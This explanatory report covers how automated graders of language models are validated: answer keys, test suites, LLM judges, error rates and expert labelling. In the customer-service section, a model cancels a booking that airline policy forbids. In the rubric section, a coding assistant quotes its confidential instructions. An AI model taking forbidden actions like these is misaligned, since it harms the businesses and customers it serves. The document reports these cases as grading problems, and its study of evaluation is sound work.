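# Automated graders of language models: how they are validated and whether their quality limits what can be measured

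## What an automated grader does and how its errors enter a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, used to evaluate a language model. The model under test is called the candidate. It produces an output for each item, such as a number, an essay or a change to a computer program. A grader turns each output into a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect", and the reported score is the average of the verdicts. A candidate with 640 accepted outputs on 1,000 items scores 64%.

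Marking by people is slow and expensive, so software does most of it. An automated evaluation is one where no human directly judges the correctness of individual items, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them. "Grader" here means whatever judges the items instead, from a one-line string comparison to a large language model. All graders make mistakes, and the mistakes don't simply cancel out in the average.

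### Answer keys, test suites and judges

The simplest kind of grader is an answer key, which consists of a stored answer and a rule for comparing it with the output. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, the candidate writes a short answer and the grader checks for an exact match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching determined at least part of the score in 81.3% of them, compared with 17.1% for grading by a language model and 13.0% for human ratings.

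Answer keys can fail in quite boring ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". This was on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research results, and it was one of several faults there. After researchers fixed them and gave the model a less restrictive software framework to act through, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95%. (So the grader can't take the blame for the whole gap.)

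For computer code, the usual grader is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the candidate's code and check how it behaves. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems, uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The candidate is given the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the candidate's change and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second passed before and should still pass. If any test fails, the output fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. A correct fix that uses another name crashes on import, and the grader rejects it.

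Neither method is much use for an essay or a piece of advice. Evaluators grade those with a judge, which is a language model used as a grader. The judge receives the item, the output and usually some instructions on what to look for. In one example from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), two chatbots were asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answer that gave three clear examples to the one that repeated itself, and wrote a short explanation. A judge can also score a single answer on its own or grade it against a reference solution.

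Judges make their own kinds of error. In the same study, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of the 20 cases. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced that to 3. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and the sample is tiny, but in at least one case the answers it was shown misled it into a wrong verdict on a problem it could solve when asked separately.

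A grader scores a candidate's output, whereas a success predictor forecasts whether the candidate will succeed on an item before it produces any output. Several papers confusingly call such a predictor an "assessor". In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), an assessor predicts another system's scores, and can do so using only the input and facts about that system. The baseline predictors in *PredictaBoard* (2025) use a numerical representation of the question's text. A success predictor learns from a grader's verdicts, so it inherits any errors in them.

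### How judges became common

The study by Zheng and colleagues is the usual starting point for judge-based grading. Others had tried the method earlier, but this was the first study to check it systematically against people. The team wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects including writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. A group of 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

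With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first part of each question. Two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, and random guessing would have given 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing. So GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, at a small fraction of the cost.

That result is real, but it shows less than its reputation suggests. The votes record which answer somebody preferred, and a preferred answer can be wrong. The 85% also depends on which models were compared. Agreement ran from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones, so the same judge would have had higher agreement on a pool with more mismatches. The votes can also be partly predicted without understanding the answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should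 Know What Changed*, found that predictors using only the surface form of the two answers could reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

The use of judges still grew quickly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes how their verdicts were used first to compare models and then to train them, both as a reward signal and as a filter on synthetic data. In healthcare, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies using judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that judges were adopted faster than they were validated. Early studies mostly validated judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but those ratings were collected inconsistently, with vague criteria and differing scales.

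### Two ways to be wrong

To say how good a grader is, we need something to compare it with. That is the reference label, the verdict we treat as true, usually from an expert. For pass-or-fail grading there are then four possibilities. Take an invented grader and 1,000 outputs, of which experts call 600 correct and 400 incorrect:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 540 | 120 |
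| Grader rejects | 60 | 280 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the probability that the grader accepts a correct output, here 540/600, or 0.9. Specificity is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one, here 280/400, or 0.7. Requiring `get_annotation` reduced the test suite's sensitivity, and accepting wrong mathematics reduced the judge's specificity.

Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

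J is 0.6 for this grader and 1 for a perfect one. A grader that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, as it should be for a grader whose verdicts carry no information.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. Here it is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, but the same grader would be right 88% of the time on 900 correct outputs and 100 incorrect ones. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix, because each is calculated from a single column of the table. This is a large part of why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, or by a simple rescaling of it, rather than by accuracy or agreement measures such as Cohen's kappa (agreement after subtracting what chance would produce).

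### From error rates to the score

The true score is the share of outputs that are correct, and the raw score is the share the grader accepts. The published score is the raw score. In the table, the true score is 60%. The raw score is 66% because the grader accepted 540 + 120 outputs.

Accepted outputs can come from only two places. Some are correct outputs that the grader rightly accepted, and their share of the total is the true score times the sensitivity. The rest are incorrect outputs that slipped through. Incorrect outputs make up (1 − true score) of the total, and the grader accepts each with probability (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives

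raw score = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity)

Strictly this is the expected raw score. On a finite benchmark the observed one will wobble around it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the case of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. A perfect candidate reads 90%, since the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of its outputs. A candidate that is always wrong reads 30%. In between:

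| True score | Raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 points |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The measured score equals the true score only when the true score is 75%. At that point, in every hundred outputs, the grader wrongly rejects 10% of the 75 correct ones and wrongly accepts 30% of the 25 incorrect ones. Both come to 7.5, so the errors cancel. The grader overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it. In general, the errors cancel at a true score of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

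Rearranging the equation shows where J comes in:

raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × true score

This equation is a straight line with slope J, so when J is 0.6, two candidates whose true scores differ by 10 points will have raw scores that differ by 6. Collot and colleagues describe the grader as a linear filter, which shrinks every true difference by the same factor and, as long as J is positive, keeps the candidates in the same order. Someone who knows the two error rates can also solve the equation for the true score.

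All of this makes the strong assumption that the error rates are the same for every candidate. Suppose candidate A has a true score of 60%, and the grader just described gives it 66%. Candidate B has a true score of 55%, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the grader's specificity on them drops to 0.5. The grader therefore gives B 72%. The worse candidate leads by 6 points, and no one could detect the error from the raw scores alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style, for example, may influence a judge's verdicts, although their main analysis lets the verdict depend only on whether the output is correct.

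### Three senses of "limit"

The claim that a bad grader limits what anyone can measure could mean at least three different things, and a grader can be bad in one sense but fine in another.

If a grader accepts only 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9), a model's expected score cannot exceed 90%, however good the model is. SWE-bench Verified seems to have had a similar ceiling. After the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

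In practice, the ceiling is not strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. A ceiling also doesn't necessarily lose information. If we know that a perfect model would score 90%, then a score of 90% is fully informative.

A low J makes differences between two candidates harder to detect, because it shrinks the measured gap between them without shrinking the random noise to match. Using more items fixes this. For scores near the middle of the range, detecting a given true gap takes roughly 1/J² times as many items as it would with a perfect grader, or nearly three times as many at J = 0.6.

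Scoring more items does not remove every error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave on a 0–5 scale, and isolated the part that comes from particular judges scoring particular candidates generously or harshly. A judge that favours one candidate does so on item after item, so averaging over more items only measures the bias more precisely. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference therefore levels off at 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of these judge-and-candidate biases. At the benchmarks' actual sizes it was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points.

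How much this matters depends heavily on the set-up. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and a panel of six current models did noticeably better. When the judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one alone, the quirks almost disappeared, but a candidate won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

**A minimum number of expert labels.** Estimating a grader's sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set of outputs that have both a grader verdict and an expert's label. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with error rates like those above and a raw score of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled outputs to get an interval for the true score narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited grader verdicts. That is close to a best case, because an always-wrong candidate would also get a raw score of 30%, so the estimated true score is zero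 and the interval can't extend below it. For a raw score of 50%, their formula gives a requirement of nearly 900 labels at 95% confidence.

Given the expert labelling this requires, it may be better for the experts to skip the grader and mark the candidate's outputs directly. Lee and colleagues found that direct marking would have been the better use of the labels for all seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, the judge GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that using it was better than direct marking.

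## Choosing a grader, and when checking is easier than solving

Graders differ mainly in the information available to them. A string comparison matches the response against a known correct answer without interpreting what it means. A judge interprets the response, but may have only the question to check a plausible response against. The options below are ordered roughly from the most fixed standard to the least. A rubric is a written list of requirements, and tools include web search, a database connection or a place to run code.

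| Grader | What it can detect | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a stored answer | A wrong final answer | Passes bad reasoning that ends in the right answer; fails right answers in an unexpected form |
| Executed tests | Code that crashes or misbehaves on the tested inputs | Passes faults that no test triggers; fails good code that breaks an unstated convention |
| Judge with a reference answer | Disagreement with the reference, however worded | Repeats errors in the reference; may fail valid alternatives to it |
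| Judge with a rubric | Whether the output meets each requirement | Ignores whatever the rubric leaves out |
| Judge with evidence or tools | False claims that the evidence can settle | Guesses where the evidence runs out |
| Judge with neither | Obvious mistakes, and mistakes in subjects the judge knows well | Passes fluent, specific, wrong answers |

It usually makes sense to use the highest row of the table that fits the task, and to combine rows where possible. The experiments below give some idea of what is lost with each step down the table.

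### What a reference answer is worth

The cleanest comparison is in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, by Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026). They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems gave 4,530 short written answers, and 20.4% were correct. All six systems used the same 14-billion-parameter model and differed only in how they looked up information.

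Three judges then marked every answer under three conditions. In one, the judge saw the correct answer and a rule for how close was close enough. In another, it saw the passages that the system had retrieved, along with any database queries and their results. In the last, it saw only the question and the answer. Converted into the measures used here, the results were:

| Judge | Shown | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw score (true: 20.4%) |
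|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 91.1% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.58 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 83.4% | 89.7% | 0.73 | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 69.9% | 0.29 | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer only | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.13 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 92.7% | 83.0% | 0.76 | 32.5% |
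| | Retrieved material | 55.5% | 74.4% | 0.30 | 31.7% |
| | Question and answer only | 77.6% | 42.0% | 0.20 | 62.1% |

Qwen3-8B, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, had a higher J with the reference answer than Claude Opus 5.5 had without it. For this task, then, giving the small model the reference answer improved grading more than replacing it with the frontier model would have.

The retrieved passages made Opus slightly stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That isn't surprising, since a judge with at most eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, Opus without the reference was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of at most 0.09).

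This is easy to miss from the raw scores alone. Opus with retrieved material gave a score of 20.8%, almost exactly the true score, even though it wrongly rejected a third of the correct answers. In this pool of answers, it happened to accept about as many incorrect answers as it rejected correct ones, so the errors nearly canceled.

The error rates also varied between candidates, so no single correction can handle them. One of the six systems could query the device database using SQL, a standard query language. Given only the question and answer, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. As a result, it gave the SQL system a score of 66.4% instead of the true 52.6%. Given the queries as well, Opus accepted only 26.0% of the wrong answers, because it could then spot bugs such as a mean in place of a median. Qwen3-14B did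 much worse. Without references, it ranked the system that looked nothing up first, though that system's true score was 4.2%.

Some of the gap, though, comes from missing conventions rather than missing knowledge. A paper may report an efficiency of 16.5% for a control cell and a higher one for its best cell, and a judge can't tell which one the question's author meant. The reference answer clarifies the question as well as giving the answer. These questions are also unusually hard to check from text, so I expect smaller losses in most subjects.

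A reference can even make grading worse when a task has several good solutions. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 workflows in which a model must call software functions, some of which depend on the results of others. Six judges graded these workflows, both with and without being shown the correct one. On hard tasks, when they weren't shown it, all six agreed with the benchmark's programmatic verdicts 77% to 82% of the time, regardless of the judge's size. Showing the correct workflow lowered agreement by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because these judges stuck too closely to it.

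### Reading code and reading proofs

A judge with a reference still only reads the output, and reading code is a poor substitute for running it. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) tested this more or less by accident. Fetanat generated new answers to 421 programming problems with a small Qwen model and two further-trained versions of it. 63% of one trained version's answers and 67% of the other's were not valid Python, usually because of a stray closing bracket, and Fetanat couldn't establish what had gone wrong with these versions.

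The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, saw the problem, a reference and the answer. It accepted 60.56% of the invalid programs from the worse of the two versions, compared with 83.35% of the valid ones. None of the 70,239 invalid programs in the study passed the execution tests.

Allowing repeated attempts almost completely hid the damage in the judge's scores. When a problem counted as solved if any one of 128 attempts passed, the worse version solved 96.44% of problems according to the judge, but 28.27% according to the tests. Requiring valid syntax as well as the judge's approval lowered the 96.44% to 66.51%. The syntax check takes almost no compute and doesn't run the program, so there is little reason to leave it out.

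The tests were too harsh, so the judge's errors explain only part of the gap between 96% and 28%. One of the two problem sets doesn't specify what the candidate should call its function. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run of the original model, the model's score on that set, with 128 attempts, rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The syntax result doesn't depend on this naming problem, but the judge is a 2024 model, and a current one might well detect the brackets.

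A mathematical proof written in ordinary prose can't be checked by running it, as a program can. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave language-model judges olympiad problems, each with a reference solution and a candidate's proof, and compared their verdicts with experts' marks out of 7, counting a 6 or 7 as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost about a hundred times as much. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The sample is too small to show which model was better, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs.

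Grayzel then marked all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark with three cheap judges and tried different ways of combining their verdicts. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three judges passed it. Experts had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. A majority vote was wrong about roughly one in four of the proofs it passed, but it passed 91% of the good proofs, compared with 78% under the strictest rule.

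The "one in seven" figure depends on the pool, in which about a third of the proofs were good. Grayzel's figures imply that the strict rule had a specificity of about 93%. If the error rates stayed the same but only a tenth of the proofs were good, more than four in ten passes would be wrong. A pass would then be poor evidence that a model had solved a particular hard problem, though the same judges may still be adequate for tracking an average.

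### Rubrics, transcripts and tools

When a task has no single right answer, a rubric can break "is this good?" into questions that do have one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 such questions about research reports and logs of coding sessions. People labelled whether each output met the requirement, and 18 models then judged the same outputs. Their score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

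The best judge on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best on coding logs, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as good as a person. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, because the final labels came from their own answers after they had resolved disagreements. Scores were probably lower on coding logs partly because the logs were longer, averaging about 49,000 tokens compared with about 7,000 for the reports.

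Some judges passed outputs that met only part of a requirement, and others added conditions that weren't in the rubric. In one example, the requirement was that a coding assistant not quote its confidential instructions. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but quoted those instructions while refusing, and the judge passed the output because the key had stayed secret.

Peng and colleagues also tested some ways of saving money or improving accuracy, using six of the models and a fifth of the data:

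- Asking about four or five requirements in one call lowered every model's score on coding logs, often by more than 10 points. On research reports it made little difference.
- Taking a majority vote over three to five runs of the same judge helped, and further runs added almost nothing. Voting removes random errors but not the ones a judge makes every time.
- Telling the judge to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding logs and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one judge may be harmful for another.

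A rubric doesn't help if the judge can't see, or doesn't look at, what matters. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. The benchmark's grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, while the judge reads the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it marked a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time.

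The two graders disagreed when, for example, the model politely cancelled a booking that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. Human annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 such forbidden changes. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, even with the policy document in its prompt. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

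A simple rule caught all 11 without using a language model, by checking whether the database had changed and whether the task called for a change. The comparison isn't entirely fair to judges, because the rule learns whether a change was called for from the answer key, which a real airline wouldn't have. Still, that one yes-or-no fact was more useful than the entire policy document.

Giving a judge tools to check an answer can in principle help it find errors that careful reading would not reveal. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that re-run code, inspect files or retrieve a cited source before deciding. The measured gains are uneven so far, but the benchmarks in the survey's comparison mostly test whether a judge shares people's preferences, and tools are unlikely to help much with that.

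### Can a weak grader assess a strong candidate?

Factorising 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Many people hope that grading is generally like this. If checking an answer is easier than finding it, we can keep measuring models after they become more capable than their graders.

The argument assumes both that an easy check exists and that the grader actually carries it out. Either can fail without the other.

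Whether a claim is easy to check depends on the claim, even within one subject. A grader can confirm that a paper reports an efficiency of 21% by opening the paper. But to confirm that 21% is the median over 300 papers, it has to find all 300 and redo the calculation, so checking is no easier than solving. "No study has found this effect" is even harder to confirm, because a single missed study that did find it makes the claim false. The high scores of judges with reference answers don't show that checking is easier than solving, because someone had already solved the problem and the judge only had to compare answers.

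Grayzel's results are consistent with this, since cheap judges matched expensive ones when they had a reference solution. Grayzel contrasts this with work by Naik and colleagues, who gave judges no reference and found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. Presumably the reference gave weaker judges information they could not work out themselves.

The other assumption fails more often than one might expect. Fetanat's judge didn't reliably check Python syntax, which is one of the easiest things to check. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem more generally by asking 11 models both to answer questions and to mark other models' answers. After controlling for whether the marked answer was correct, the correlation between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to mark answers to it was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of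 judge and dataset in the main results.

The judges also called too many answers correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points depending on the judge, averaged over the datasets. They often passed wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves, much as GPT-4 did with the mathematics answers in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. These are older models, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures today, but knowing the answer and using it to check someone else's are clearly separate abilities.

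Lin and colleagues found a partial remedy, which is to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this improved judging by models that could answer more than about half of the questions. It made weaker models worse judges, since a judge with a wrong reference will reject correct answers. The technique is sensible, but it gives up the original hope of relying on checking being easier than solving, because the judge has to solve the problem first.

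The argument that checking is easier than solving holds best when a program does the checking. A program can substitute a number back into an equation or run code on a thousand inputs, and a confident explanation doesn't make it more likely to accept a wrong answer. But it checks only what someone thought to test.

The advantage of checking over solving is much weaker for long reports, advice and open-ended research. A report can be wrong because of something it omits, and nothing on the page points to the omission. Whether advice is good may depend on facts about the person, or on what happens next year. Checking that a discovery is new requires knowing everything already published, and checking an experimental result may require repeating the experiment.

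Peng and colleagues' scores of over 90% on research reports are consistent with this, because people had written the rubrics and the team had removed requirements that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify from the available evidence. The judges were good at checking reports against a list, but experts had already decided what belonged on it, which is a large part of marking a report.

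Professional writing can be difficult to grade for the same reason. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) raised early doubts about language-model judges on tasks that need specialised knowledge in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, which can be graded with an answer key. When another language model marked their legal writing, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

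### Formal proof

Computer-checked proof best supports the argument that checking is easier than solving. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel then checks whether the proof establishes the theorem. If the proof passes, nobody needs to read it, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out. Checking takes no mathematical talent, and the kernel can check a proof that no living person could have found.

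The kernel has a specificity very close to 1. However, a proof can bypass some of its checks by adding its own axioms or using one of a few commands that skip part of the checking, so evaluators need to look for both. The kernel can also have bugs. The Poincaré project therefore ran a second, independently written kernel and used a separate tool to confirm that the proof used only permitted axioms.

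Lean is weaker on sensitivity, because it cannot check a correct proof written in ordinary prose until someone translates it into Lean. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

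The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one the author announced. Suppose the file contains a theorem about every even prime number greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is true whatever it claims about them, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. A formal statement can also be slightly weaker than the original, which is harder to notice.

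*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on 100 conjectures, used language models to look for mismatches between the Lean statements and the original conjectures. One model translated each Lean statement literally into English, with instructions not to fix mistakes. Another compared the translation with the original conjecture and listed the differences. This is a reasonable filter, but it reintroduces a fallible judge into a process meant to avoid one. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that nobody had yet done so systematically for many results, including OpenAI's October papers.

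OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, shows how much work this can leave for people. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal proof.

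The committee had finished by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the hard question for a problem like this was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. A kernel cannot check attribution, and the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

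## Comparing the grader with expert labels

Few graders are as dependable as the Lean kernel, so anyone relying on a particular grader has to test it. Evaluators usually do this by comparing its verdicts with those of subject experts. Several experts label each output in a sample blind, and the evaluators measure how much the experts agree with each other and then how much the grader agrees with them. Good labels are slow and expensive to get, and the same labels can make a grader look excellent or poor depending on which statistic the evaluators use.

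### Collecting the labels

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly complete example. The benchmark has 413 research questions about US law, each with about nine yes-or-no criteria that a correct answer must meet. A judge, GPT-5.4, decides whether each criterion is met. Before using it, the team had three attorneys mark 45 model-written answers to 15 of the questions, 341 criteria in all. The team had three candidate judges mark the same criteria and compared their marks with the attorneys' majority verdict.

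The sample should come from the outputs that the grader will mark, and should include every candidate, because a grader's error rates can differ a lot between candidates (as they did for the solar-cell systems). It also needs enough incorrect outputs. If 95% of a candidate's answers are right, a sample of 200 will include only about ten incorrect answers, which is far too few to estimate specificity. Adding outputs from weaker candidates provides more errors, but these may be more obvious than the errors in the outputs the grader will mark later.

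Researchers who use expert labels to choose between judges or prompts should hold some labels back for the final measurement. The prompt that scores best out of five on a given sample does so partly by luck, so its score on that sample tends to overstate how well it agrees with the experts.

"Blind" means that the experts don't see the grader's verdict, the candidate's name or each other's labels. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It introduces BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school cases, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each answer against a checklist. To test this grader, three annotators with experience of grading such cases each wrote their own checklist and marked the answer before seeing the automated checklist and score.

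The scores annotators gave before seeing the automated ones were within 10 percentage points of them 40% of the time. After seeing the automated scores, the annotators rated 96% of them "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable", and in 74% of cases they preferred the automated score to their own or called the two equivalent. These later ratings alone would have given a much more favorable picture of the grader. The difference is partly reasonable, since two different scores for an open-ended answer can both be defensible, but it is also easier to accept a plausible score than to arrive at it independently.

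Several experts are necessary because a single expert's labels contain an unknown number of mistakes. With three, a majority vote removes some mistakes, and how often the experts disagree gives a rough idea of how many they made.

### Raw agreement, kappa and Youden's J

Suppose the experts have labelled 200 outputs, and the grader has marked them too:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
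|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 176 | 16 |
| Grader rejects | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 180 | 20 |

Raw agreement is the share of the grader's verdicts that match the reference labels. Here it is (176 + 4)/200, or 90%. But the grader caught only 4 of the 20 errors, and a grader that accepted everything would also have scored 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

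Chance agreement is how often we would expect the raters to agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. The experts accept 90% of the outputs and the grader accepts 96%, so by chance both would accept 0.96 × 0.90 of them and both would reject 0.04 × 0.10, for a total of 0.868. The observed agreement is 0.900, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.868)/(1 − 0.868), or 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

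Sensitivity is 176/180, or 0.98, and specificity is 4/20, or 0.20, so Youden's J is 0.18. For the grader that accepts everything, kappa and J are both zero.

Unlike J, kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. A grader with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 has a J of 0.8. If half of the outputs are correct, its kappa is also 0.8, but if 95% are correct, its kappa falls to 0.43.

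Kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones when every reference label is the same. This happens with RewardBench, a benchmark for judges that consists of pairs of responses, one better than the other. The standard way of loading it for this kind of test always puts the better response first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that kappa is then zero for every judge. When they shuffled the order within each pair, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

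The most useful figures to report for a pass-or-fail grader are sensitivity and specificity, along with the number of incorrect outputs used to estimate specificity. In the table above, the observed specificity of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true specificity from about 6% to 44%. Kappa is still useful for comparing the experts with each other because it treats both raters alike, whereas J requires us to treat one of them as the truth.

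### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Experts may disagree because one of them misread the output, and collecting more labels helps with this. They may also disagree because the instructions leave an important term undefined, in which case the fix is to define the term and label the items again. But sometimes an item supports more than one verdict, and then a majority vote produces a "correct" label that many competent people would reject.

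Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this last case in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. One of their tasks is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, which can depend on the cultural setting or on how the rater understands "toxic". Normally the rater has to choose yes or no, even if both seem reasonable, and people and language models may make that forced choice differently.

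Raw agreement on forced choices can favour the wrong judge. In an invented example, 30 of 100 comments could reasonably go either way. Judge A recognises the same 30 as the experts do and agrees with them on the other 70. When forced to choose, though, the experts call the unclear comments "not toxic" and judge A calls them "toxic", so raw agreement is 70%. Judge B gets ten of the clear comments wrong but happens to answer "not toxic" when in doubt, as the experts do, so its raw agreement is 90%.

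Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people and automated judges mark every verdict they consider reasonable, then comparing the sets. Whoever uses the judge can decide what to do with comments marked both toxic and non-toxic. A content filter might block them, while a benchmark might leave them out.

Researchers can't use ordinary yes-or-no labels to work out afterwards which answers a rater considered reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, forced choices reveal these sets of reasonable answers only if there is an option for every combination. For a yes-or-no task, adding a "maybe" option is enough, provided the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

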